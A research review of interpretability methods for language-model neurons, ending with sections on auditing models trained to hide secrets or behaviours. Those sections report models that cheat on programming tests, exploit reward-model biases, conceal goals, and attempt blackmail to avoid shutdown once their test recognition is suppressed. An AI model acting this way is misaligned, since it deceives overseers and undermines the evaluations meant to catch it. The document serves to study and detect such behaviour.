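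The researchers then removed single channels from the gate vector. The neuron's activation fell almost to zero on texts that matched the removed channel, but hardly changed on texts that matched other channels. Removing the matching channel was bound to lower the activation more than removing another, because they had matched each text to the channel that its hidden state pointed towards most. The small effect on the other texts is more informative, because it would not have happened if the channels had overlapped heavily.

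They tested output vectors by substituting each vector for a word in a word-repetition prompt and counting how often the model wrote a channel's top tokens. Removing that channel lowered the count by 87 to 90 percent. Removing another of the neuron's channels raised it by 14 to 24 percent on average, although the effect varied widely.

### Do more meanings make a better description?

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined up to 50 channel descriptions into one short text for each sign of a neuron's activation. A judge model was given an activating passage and chose between this text and a rival one. One rival was the description by Choi and colleagues, whose pipeline relies on top snippets. ROTATE won 63 to 69 percent of the comparisons on passages from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, that ranked 100th to 500th for the neuron. One would expect a method based on top snippets to be weak on these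 lower-ranked passages.

For the other method compared, a language model described the neuron from its 20 top snippets and its vocabulary projections. This much simpler method nearly tied with ROTATE on the top 100 Pile passages. Splitting the weights therefore adds little for anyone interested mainly in a neuron's strongest activations. ROTATE did better than this method on moderate activations and on web text from another corpus.

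The contest's rules favour descriptions that list many themes. The researchers told the judge that a description should win if at least one of its themes explains the passage, and should not lose because of the others. For one Llama neuron, ROTATE's description lists the word "the", workplace interactions, code, strength, logins, compass directions and possibly female names. It won on a cruise review in which the neuron fired on "the". All the test passages activate the neuron, so the contest can't penalise a description for including themes that don't. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that measure only recall. A fairer contest would also test whether the neuron fires on passages chosen to fit one of the listed themes.

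The researchers acknowledge that the method has other limits. It can find only what shows up in the vocabulary, so it misses neurons that adjust the model's confidence or respond to a token's position. The main tests cover only two layers in each of two models.

### Neurons or learned features?

If researchers must split a neuron before they can describe it, perhaps they should start from a different unit. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) argues for learned features. It claims that an interpretable feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, as superposition would imply. A circuit made of neurons would then be either too large to study or unable to separate what a layer does in general from what it does on one input. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP block with a wider one in which few units are active at a time.

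Arora and colleagues reply that learned features also have drawbacks. They only approximate the model, leaving an error term that nobody can interpret. A feature may split into several narrower ones or lose some of its cases to another feature. Applying features to successive versions of a model during training also takes extra computation, whereas neurons are already part of each version.

Their evidence is the small neuron circuits they found for subject-verb agreement. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness and completeness. Suppose the full model prefers "are" to "is" by 4 logits, and this preference vanishes when every unit is fixed at its average. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.8 logits, its faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. If the rest of the model gives a preference of 0.2 logits without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit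 would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

The neuron circuits were as small as circuits of autoencoder features only when the researchers ranked the neurons with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients. RelP holds the model's nonlinear parts, such as the attention weights, at their values for the given input, so that a single backward pass can estimate each neuron's contribution. Some of the earlier evidence against neurons may therefore have been due to the methods used to rank them.

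The researchers also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

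This shows that a small number of neurons can control a behaviour and that their descriptions can help to find them, but not that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron that helps to produce "Austin" here may do something unrelated in a poem, and studying the circuit for one task would never reveal this. A circuit with few neurons can also be complicated. In the work on verb agreement, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

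A more radical answer is to train models whose neurons are easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which most weights are fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. In a forum post, *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers say such models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that they are unlikely ever to train frontier models this way.

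Small circuits can also be misleading in these models. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results and gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method finds circuits that don't match what the full model does. A circuit pruned to do a task well with few parts may do it differently from the full model. Arora and colleagues' completeness score is a partial safeguard, because it also tests whether the rest of the model can no longer do the task once the circuit is removed.

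## Comparing what triggers a neuron with what it does

Snippets show what a neuron's input vector responds to, and vocabulary projection shows what its output vector adds to the residual stream. The MLP formula does not require these two vectors to be related. A neuron that fires on "France" could promote "Paris", promote "wine" or lower the score of "France" itself, so a snippet label and a list of promoted tokens can differ even when both are correct.

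*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the idea of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A mistake in either description could also produce such a mismatch, so a researcher has to test both before concluding that a neuron fires on one thing and promotes another.

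### Neurons that never fire

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative inputs with zero, so at every token a neuron either fires or outputs exactly zero. The researchers ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the models, including Reddit posts, legal documents and code, and looked for neurons that never fired.

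In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated. These "dead" neurons occurred only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The exception was the 350-million-parameter model, which had none and which normalises the hidden state after each block instead of before, so a seemingly minor design choice can change the findings.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words. These patterns are few enough that a large model can have neurons dedicated to some of them, and such neurons will fire rarely. A neuron that never fired may have a trigger too rare to appear in the sample, or no trigger at all. If a trigger occurs once in 10 million tokens on average, a sample of 20 million tokens has about a 14 percent chance of not containing it. If it occurs once in 100 million,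 that chance is about 82 percent.

Snippet tagging can produce a description for a dead neuron. The program fills the neuron's list with passages that all have an activation of zero, and a language model can usually find something they share. Storing the activation with each snippet prevents this in OPT, where a dead neuron's activations are exactly zero. In models with smoother activation functions, such as GPT-2 or Llama, activations are rarely exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a threshold below which the top snippets are not worth describing.

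A unit's output can also suggest inputs that might activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B that appeared dead in Neuronpedia's data, and wrote prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. Of the features from the residual stream, 62 percent activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1 percent of those from MLP layers. In most of these cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. Models often have unusual hidden states that close to the start of a text, so these features may still never activate in ordinary passages.

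### Neurons that suppress their own trigger

Voita and colleagues also searched OPT for token detectors, neurons that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. They counted a neuron as a token detector if a set of up to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations, and if it fired at least 95 percent of the time one of those tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 percent of its neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

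These would be ideal neurons for snippet tagging, since their snippets all contain the same word. But when the researchers projected the output vectors onto the vocabulary, they found that many of the neurons suppress that word:

| Fires on | Promotes | Suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| "title", "titles" | "holder", "holders", "sponsor" | "title", "titles", "category" |
| "weather" | "patterns", "conditions" | "weather" |
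| "school", "schools" | "girl", "boy", "district" | "school", "schools" |

The hidden state at "weather" starts out as the vector for that word, and by the last layer it has to predict the next one. In OPT, token detectors seem to promote likely next words, such as "patterns", and to remove the original word directly rather than leave it to be outweighed by what later layers add.

More than 80 percent of the token detectors had output vectors pointing away from their triggers, compared with about half expected by chance. The trigger was not always among the most suppressed tokens, so the table shows particularly clear cases. Voita and colleagues inferred the suppression from the weights and did not test it by removing the neurons. Still, snippet labels could mislead someone trying to steer a model, because raising the activation of a neuron labelled "weather" may make the model less likely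 to write the word.

Larger models had more token detectors. These detectors were already common in the first layer of models with at least 13 billion parameters, while in smaller models their number rose over the early layers and then fell. The 66-billion-parameter model had detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens in any one layer but over 10,000 across all layers, because each layer mostly covered different tokens. The researchers found similar patterns for sequences of two and three tokens.

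### Neurons that track position

For some neurons, the words in the snippets are irrelevant. Voita and colleagues found these by measuring how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron fires:

I = (1/T) Σ_p [f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

f_p is how often the neuron fires at position p, f is how often it fires overall, and T is the number of positions, 2,048. A neuron counted as positional if its score, I, was above 0.05. A neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second has a score of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). One that fires 60 percent of the time in the first half and 40 percent in the second scores 0.02.

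OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters relied heavily on neurons that switch on and off at regular intervals along the input. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons had similar patterns, each shifted by a different amount, so together they covered every position. Larger models had none of these neurons. Their positional neurons had broader patterns, such as firing up to a certain position. Positional neurons also developed in a small model that the researchers trained without position information in its input.

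Neither snippets nor projection would identify a neuron whose activation depends on position. Its snippets have no theme, and its output vector doesn't seem to promote a meaningful set of tokens. The Llama-3-8B snippet dataset can't show the dependence at all, because it includes only one position from each input. Plotting average activation against position would show it immediately.

### Comparing a neuron's weight vectors

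A faster way to compare what triggers a neuron with what it does is to calculate the cosine between its input and output vectors. A cosine near 1 means that the neuron adds more of what it detects, and a cosine near −1 means that it removes what it detects. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) did this for 12 models, including several from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The calculation took less than a minute per model.

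Gated neurons complicate the comparison because they have two input vectors. Suppose w_in and w_out are both (1, 0) and w_gate is (0, 1). For the hidden state (2, 3), the activation is SiLU(3) × 2, or about 5.7, so the neuron adds (5.7, 0). For (−2, 3), it adds (−5.7, 0). When the gate is open, as it is in both cases, the neuron strengthens the hidden state's first component. Gerstner and Schütze call this conditional enrichment. If w_out were (−1, 0), the neuron would weaken that component instead, which they call conditional depletion.

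They defined six classes, counting two vectors as aligned if their cosine was above 0.5 and as opposed if it was below −0.5. These are the shares in OLMo-7B:

| Class | Direction of the output vector | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | Close to neither input vector | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | Along w_in only | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | Along or against w_gate only | 6.8% |
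| Conditional depletion | Against w_in only | 3.5% |
| Depletion | Against w_in, and along or against w_gate | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | Along w_in, and along or against w_gate | 0.1% |

The label "orthogonal output" is too strong for many of the neurons in the first row. The cosine between two random vectors with 4,096 entries is typically about 0.02 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.3 is far from chance but still falls below the cut-off. Even an output vector that is exactly perpendicular to the input vector can have a similar meaning. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), which could be the vector for a token.

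In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the hidden state contains "Ireland", and that the later ones remove information that is no longer needed. In OPT, however, the neurons that suppress their triggers are in the early layers, so results from OPT may not apply to gated models such as Llama.

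You also can't tell from the weights what a gated neuron usually does. When the gate is slightly negative, SiLU gives a small negative number, so an enrichment neuron weakly removes what it detects. In the activation data for their tool GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons with a higher cosine between w_in and w_out tend to have a positive gate less often. Some neurons that look like enrichment neurons may therefore weakly remove what they detect on most text.

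Gerstner and Schütze also describe a stranger mismatch, in a neuron that promotes "when" even though many of its strongest activations are on "at", in places where "at once" would fit. "At when" is not normal English, but they found it online in what looked like a machine-written paraphrase that had replaced "once" with its synonym "when". They suspect that the training data contained the same error. If so, both descriptions of the neuron are accurate, and the error in the data explains the mismatch.

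Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, compared each neuron's output vector with the average direction that raises its activation on real text. They trained ungated models with up to 405 million parameters. In the largest, 83.2 percent of neurons had output vectors pointing against that direction, compared with half before training. Partway through training, they also shuffled the output vectors among the neurons and then continued training. The output vectors adjusted to their new input vectors, partly restoring the match, while the input vectors barely changed. Training therefore links the two vectors, even though nothing in the formula requires it.

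Oh and colleagues then checked which neurons noticeably change the next-token logits, using a quarter of the gap between the top two logits as the cut-off. Only one neuron in twelve passed, and most of these were in the last quarter of the network. About seven in ten neurons worked against their own input direction and had little effect on the logits, but neurons in later blocks responded to what they added. They conclude that vocabulary projection describes only the neurons that passed. That fraction depends on the cut-off, and many small changes to the logits can add up. Still, the result suggests that outside the last layers, a mismatch between a neuron's snippets and its projection is often not worth explaining, because promoting those tokens isn't the neuron's main effect.

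### Testing each description on both sides

To find out how much a description from one side reveals about the other, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of writing one. GPT-4o mini wrote all the new descriptions, but from different evidence:

- The snippet method uses the texts that activate the feature most.
- The projection method uses the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary projection.
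- The token-change method fixes the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average.

Unlike projection, the token-change method needs a few runs of the model, but it also picks up effects that pass through later layers.

Each description then had to pass two tests. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers took the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average was higher for the first five. In the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature fixed at several high values. It then repeated this with two other features chosen at random. A judge model read the description and picked the matching set of texts from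 the three.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. The second row uses descriptions published by Choi and colleagues, who kept the description with the best simulation score for each neuron.

| Evidence | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output | Gemma features, input | Gemma features, output |
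|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top snippets | 85.6 | 36.9 | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| Top snippets, best of many | 89.8 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Projection | 71.2 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| Token change | 74.0 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| All three, in one description | 86.2 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| All three descriptions joined | 84.9 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 66.9 |

Snippets do best on the input test, and projection and token changes do best on the output test, largely because each test repeats the method used to collect the evidence. Snippets are texts that activate the feature, and the input test checks new texts of the same kind. Projection lists the tokens whose logits the output vector raises, and the output test adds a large amount of that vector. The token-change method makes the same intervention as the output test.

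Combining the evidence clearly helped for the Gemma features but was mostly a compromise for the Llama neurons. For those neurons, the single combined description did about as well as the snippet-based description on the input test, but scored four points below the projection-based one on the output test.

Guessing would give 33 percent on the output test, so snippet descriptions of Llama's neurons reveal very little about what the neurons make the model write. Even projection reaches only 45.8 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers are hard to steer because they change the residual stream gradually. The scores may also be low because many neurons affect the output through later layers at ordinary activations, while the test forces them to high values.

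The input scores look much better, but their baseline is also higher. A meaningless description of a neuron would pass about half the time, because one of the two averages has to be higher. An autoencoder feature is often exactly zero on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure, so its baseline is lower and its input scores are not comparable with those of neurons.

The researchers also compared snippet and projection descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma features. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 percent, the projection description was a more general version of the same idea. For the remaining 13 percent, the two had no clear relation. The researchers compared only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs are probably more common among features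 in general.

### Describing groups of neurons from both sides

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes what triggers a neuron separately from what it does. It starts from a circuit of neurons for a particular task and calculates two profiles for each neuron on each prompt. The input attribution estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The output contribution estimates how much the neuron adds to each of the model's leading next-token logits. Both use derivatives through all the layers between the neuron and the tokens or logits, so they include indirect effects that snippets and the logit lens leave out.

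The program then groups neurons whose input and output profiles are both similar. If two neurons have an input similarity of a and an output similarity of b, their overall similarity is 2ab / (a + b), after the program replaces negative values with zero. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that fire on the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore end up in different groups. If they were in the same group, their effects would partly cancel when someone steered the group.

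For each group of neurons, ADAG has one language model write several candidate descriptions of the inputs and another write several of the outputs. It keeps the input description and the output description whose predictions correlate best with the real profiles, a measure much like a simulation score. ADAG's first test was the circuit that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Across eight groups, human and automatic descriptions averaged about the same on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the automatic ones scored higher on outputs (0.81 against 0.65).

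The group labelled "state" shows why one label may not be enough. The human description scored 0.93 on the group's inputs but only 0.48 on its outputs, while the automatic descriptions scored 0.98 and 0.81, though the automatic method had the advantage of several attempts. The descriptions cover only what the neurons do in this task.

The ADAG experiments also show how much a short snippet can leave out. For a random sample of Llama's neurons, the eight tokens before the firing token were enough to explain most of the activation only in the first three layers. The first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was, more than half the time, at a token before the one where the prediction was made. Looking only at the word where a neuron fires and the word that comes next would miss both the earlier text that helps activate the neuron and the neuron's effect on later predictions.

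### A procedure for one neuron

These methods can be combined to study a single neuron:

1. Project the output vector and the input vectors onto the vocabulary, and calculate the cosines between them. Note whether any token scores stand out.
2. Run text from two different sources through the model. Save snippets from the whole range of activations, separately for each combination of signs if the neuron has a gate. Store the activation and the position with each snippet.
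3. Write one description of what makes the neuron fire, using the snippets, and another of what it promotes and suppresses, using the projection.
4. Test the first description on new sentences, including some that nearly fit it.
5. Test the second by removing the neuron on ordinary text where it fires, and recording which logits change.
6. If the changes don't match the projection, trace the neuron's influence through later layers and to later tokens.

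These are some ways in which the results can disagree, with the step to question, if any:

| Disagreement | What to question |
|---|---|
| The projection is clear, but the neuron never fires | Step 2. The text may not contain the trigger, so try the tokens from step 1. |
| The two text sources give different patterns | Step 3. The first description may cover only one of several meanings. |
| The snippets have a theme, but new sentences on that theme don't activate the neuron | Step 3. The neuron may respond to something narrower, or to position. |
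| The neuron seems to suppress its own trigger | Step 2. Check the sign of the activation, because a negative one reverses the projection. If it is positive, the suppression may be real. |
| Removing the neuron changes different tokens from those in the projection | Step 1. The neuron may act mainly through later layers or the final normalisation. |
| Removing the neuron changes nothing | Step 5. Other neurons may be doing the same job, or the text may not need it. |
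| The snippets and the projection have different themes, but both descriptions pass their tests | None. The neuron fires on one thing and promotes another. |

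## Reading hidden knowledge and intentions

A readout of a model's hidden states could be most useful when the model encodes something that its answers don't reveal. An auditor, meaning a person or program that checks a model for unwanted behaviour, can already question the model, so a lens is worth adding only if it reveals what questioning misses. To test this, researchers train models to hide something and then measure which tools help an auditor discover it.

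### Models with a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of models that keep secrets. The Taboo model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. The Base64 model follows an instruction encoded as letters and digits in its prompt, without revealing it. The gender model gives advice that suits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. Neither the word nor the gender is stated in the training data, so the Taboo and gender models have to infer their secrets.

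The auditor was a small language model. It received one prompt, the reply and, in some trials, the tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at a middle layer (100 tokens for Taboo, 200 for gender). It was also told what kind of secret to look for. The researchers chose where to apply the lens based on the secret, so for gender they applied it at words such as "my" in the user's question. An auditor with no information about the secret would have had to search much more widely.

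On everyday prompts, such as a request for a hint or for advice about posture, the lens tokens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers used tokens from the original model, before it was trained to keep the secret. These tokens gave no benefit and sometimes misled the auditor, so the improvement came from the secret. The exception was Base64, which the original model could already partly decode.

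When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the lens still helped with gender and Base64 but hardly at all with Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without using its secret, so the hidden state may contain no trace of it.

Black-box methods, which need no access to the model's internals, did better. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Another method makes the model write the user's next message, because its training in secrecy may apply only to its own replies. On the gender and Base64 models, these methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. They depend on good wording, though. In preliminary trials on the gender model, ten openings had success rates from 45 to 88 percent.

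The lens found information that was missing from the reply, but a well-chosen prompt could usually get the model to reveal the same information. The lens looked much better on Taboo in an earlier draft, for which the researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, so the researchers then added ten times as much ordinary chat data to make the test more realistic.

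### Fourteen hidden behaviours

The logit lens is especially well suited to finding a secret word, because the answer is a token. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 14 behaviours that are harder to reduce to a token, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

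The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat freely with the audited model, had at most one extra tool, and made ten guesses at the end. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside its usual chat format.

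The logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The tool applied it at layer 50 for 50 general questions, and kept only the positions where the lens's prediction was very different from the model's final prediction. This filter seems a sensible way to look for things missing from the output, but it may also have selected many positions where the lens was wrong, because a biased lens's predictions also differ from the output, as the results on GPT-Neo showed.

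Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or change activations, including the lens, autoencoder features and steering vectors. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Training material | Training against confession | Change in success rate compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
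| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The tools helped only on the models that were already easiest to audit. Nobody knows which of the tested models a model with naturally acquired bad behaviour would resemble, so relying on a tool that works only on the easiest ones is risky.

Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduces the expected test results. Its autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent did better with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. It identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with autoencoder features, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

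### Recognising a test

Neither of these comparisons includes the Jacobian lens, a later method that corrects a hidden state by its average effect on later output. The evidence for it as an auditing tool comes mainly from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, it showed "threat" and "survival". These words appeared before the model had written anything, but any attentive reader might think of them too. By themselves, they show that the model understood the plot, but they are weaker evidence that it was considering blackmail.

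The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, as if the model recognised the scenario as a test. To see whether this affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 such tokens from the hidden states and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from 0.

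The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. But the 13 attempts suggest that an evaluation can make a model look safer than it is.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda offers a more mundane explanation. Removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing words such as "fake". If the model never writes that it is being tested, its later reasoning will differ, even if it recognised the test internally. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If the blackmail rate in those runs had been about 7 percent, as in the altered runs, the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. This supports Nanda's view, although runs of the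 same prompt are not fully independent and the unaltered runs without a stated suspicion may be unusual in other ways. Banning the words from the output while leaving the hidden states alone would be a more direct test.

Another experiment on the same scenario shows how a lens can correct a label based on snippets. One autoencoder feature fired on hoax science papers and on the blackmail prompt. Its top snippets were scientific prose on subjects such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so a reader might have labelled it "technical writing", but its Jacobian lens readout included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". With the feature suppressed, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

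### Traces of training

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, the model adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models score this highly, and it conceals the reason. At the start of its replies, the lens's top 25 tokens included "reward" and "bias", even when the question was 17 times 23. In a comparison model without this training, neither word appeared on any prompt. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the trained model at the same positions.

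The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each reply to begin with "I", and counted words from a fixed list, including "fake", "trick" and "secretly", among the top ten tokens at that position. The cheating model had many more of these words than a clean comparison model, which had almost none. Later safety training only partly removed them.

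However, the words were already common earlier in training, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for cheating. They may therefore reflect those documents as much as any intention. They also appeared on requests that included no tests to cheat on. The words could help identify a suspicious model, but they don't show which of its answers are dishonest.

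Nanda was impressed by the "reward" and "bias" result because researchers had found the hidden objective hard to uncover. He also warned that this kind of training can make a model represent its special subject all the time, as happened with the Taboo models in the early draft. Comparison with a model without this training can't rule that out, because it shows only that the training put the words there. A model that learned the same goal gradually, along with many other things, might show no such words when asked to multiply 17 by 23.

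### False alarms and missed concepts

A lens produces so many tokens that some will look alarming by chance. Reading the top 25 tokens at ten layers and 1,000 text positions gives 250,000 entries. If these were random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000, words from a list of 30 alarming ones would appear about 75 times. Real readouts aren't random, but a researcher who searches them for a telling word will often find one, especially after learning what the model did.

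Fixed word lists and comparison models reduce this problem. They can show that a word is unusually common, but they don't show that an auditor who didn't know the answer would have picked it out from neighbours such as "chat" and "assistant". *AuditBench* is a harder test in this respect because its agent had to produce the hypothesis itself.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tried a score for test awareness that doesn't require anyone to pick out words afterwards. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens, minus the average for a hundred unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". It rose when the researchers steered a model towards recognising a test. When they rewrote 11 sets of evaluation prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all of them, and the fall was statistically significant on 8. But 6 of 16 evaluations scored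 no higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

The researchers also checked the score against natural language autoencoders, another method, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken test awareness. A flagged position had a higher score than an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time. But flagged positions are so rare that most alarms based on the score would still be false. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, a cut-off that catches about three quarters of the flagged positions would also catch a fifth of the others, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would match a flag. The researchers present the score only as a proof of concept, and suggest having a language model filter out obvious mistakes, such as alarms triggered by a conversation about novels.

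The opposite error is harder to measure. A plan may have no single-token name, and a habit that training has made automatic may never appear in the lens. For these reasons, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest explanations early in an investigation and other methods to check them. In the best example, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some search results without saying why. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the results, which suggested the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

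### Sentences instead of tokens

Some newer methods describe a hidden state in sentences, so they can express ideas that no single token represents. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Given activations from a Taboo model, one oracle identified the secret word, "tree", and the model's aim in the game. In *AuditBench*, oracles were among the best activation-based tools, and they helped the agent identify the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

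An oracle can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. For example, if a model is reading a fraudulent email, the oracle could work out what the email says and report that the model suspects fraud, when only the oracle had drawn that conclusion. A tuned lens can also infer something before the model does, but an oracle can infer far more because it is a whole language model.

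*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method with a built-in check. One language model describes an activation in words, and another has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together, so a description that leaves out important information earns a lower reward. The check is less effective at catching made-up details, because a false detail doesn't lower the reward if the second model ignores it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

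Both methods take much more computation than a lens. The autoencoder requires training two language models, and the oracle tool in *AuditBench* ran five queries for every token of 50 prompts. The Jacobian lens needs no training, and once its matrices are computed, each reading takes little more than two matrix multiplications.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lens with natural language autoencoders by giving each to an auditing agent, which judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The lens did about as well as the autoencoders on four transcripts. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10, while the autoencoders scored 10.0 and 9.9. The agent didn't have to think of the claims itself. Taking the correct answers from the earlier autoencoder study also favoured the autoencoders.

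In one of the two transcripts where the lens did worse, the model replied in Russian to an English message about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. According to the autoencoder, the model already represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions. Either the lens missed something that the model represented, or the autoencoder was wrong. A benchmark that takes its answers from the autoencoder can't be used to determine which.
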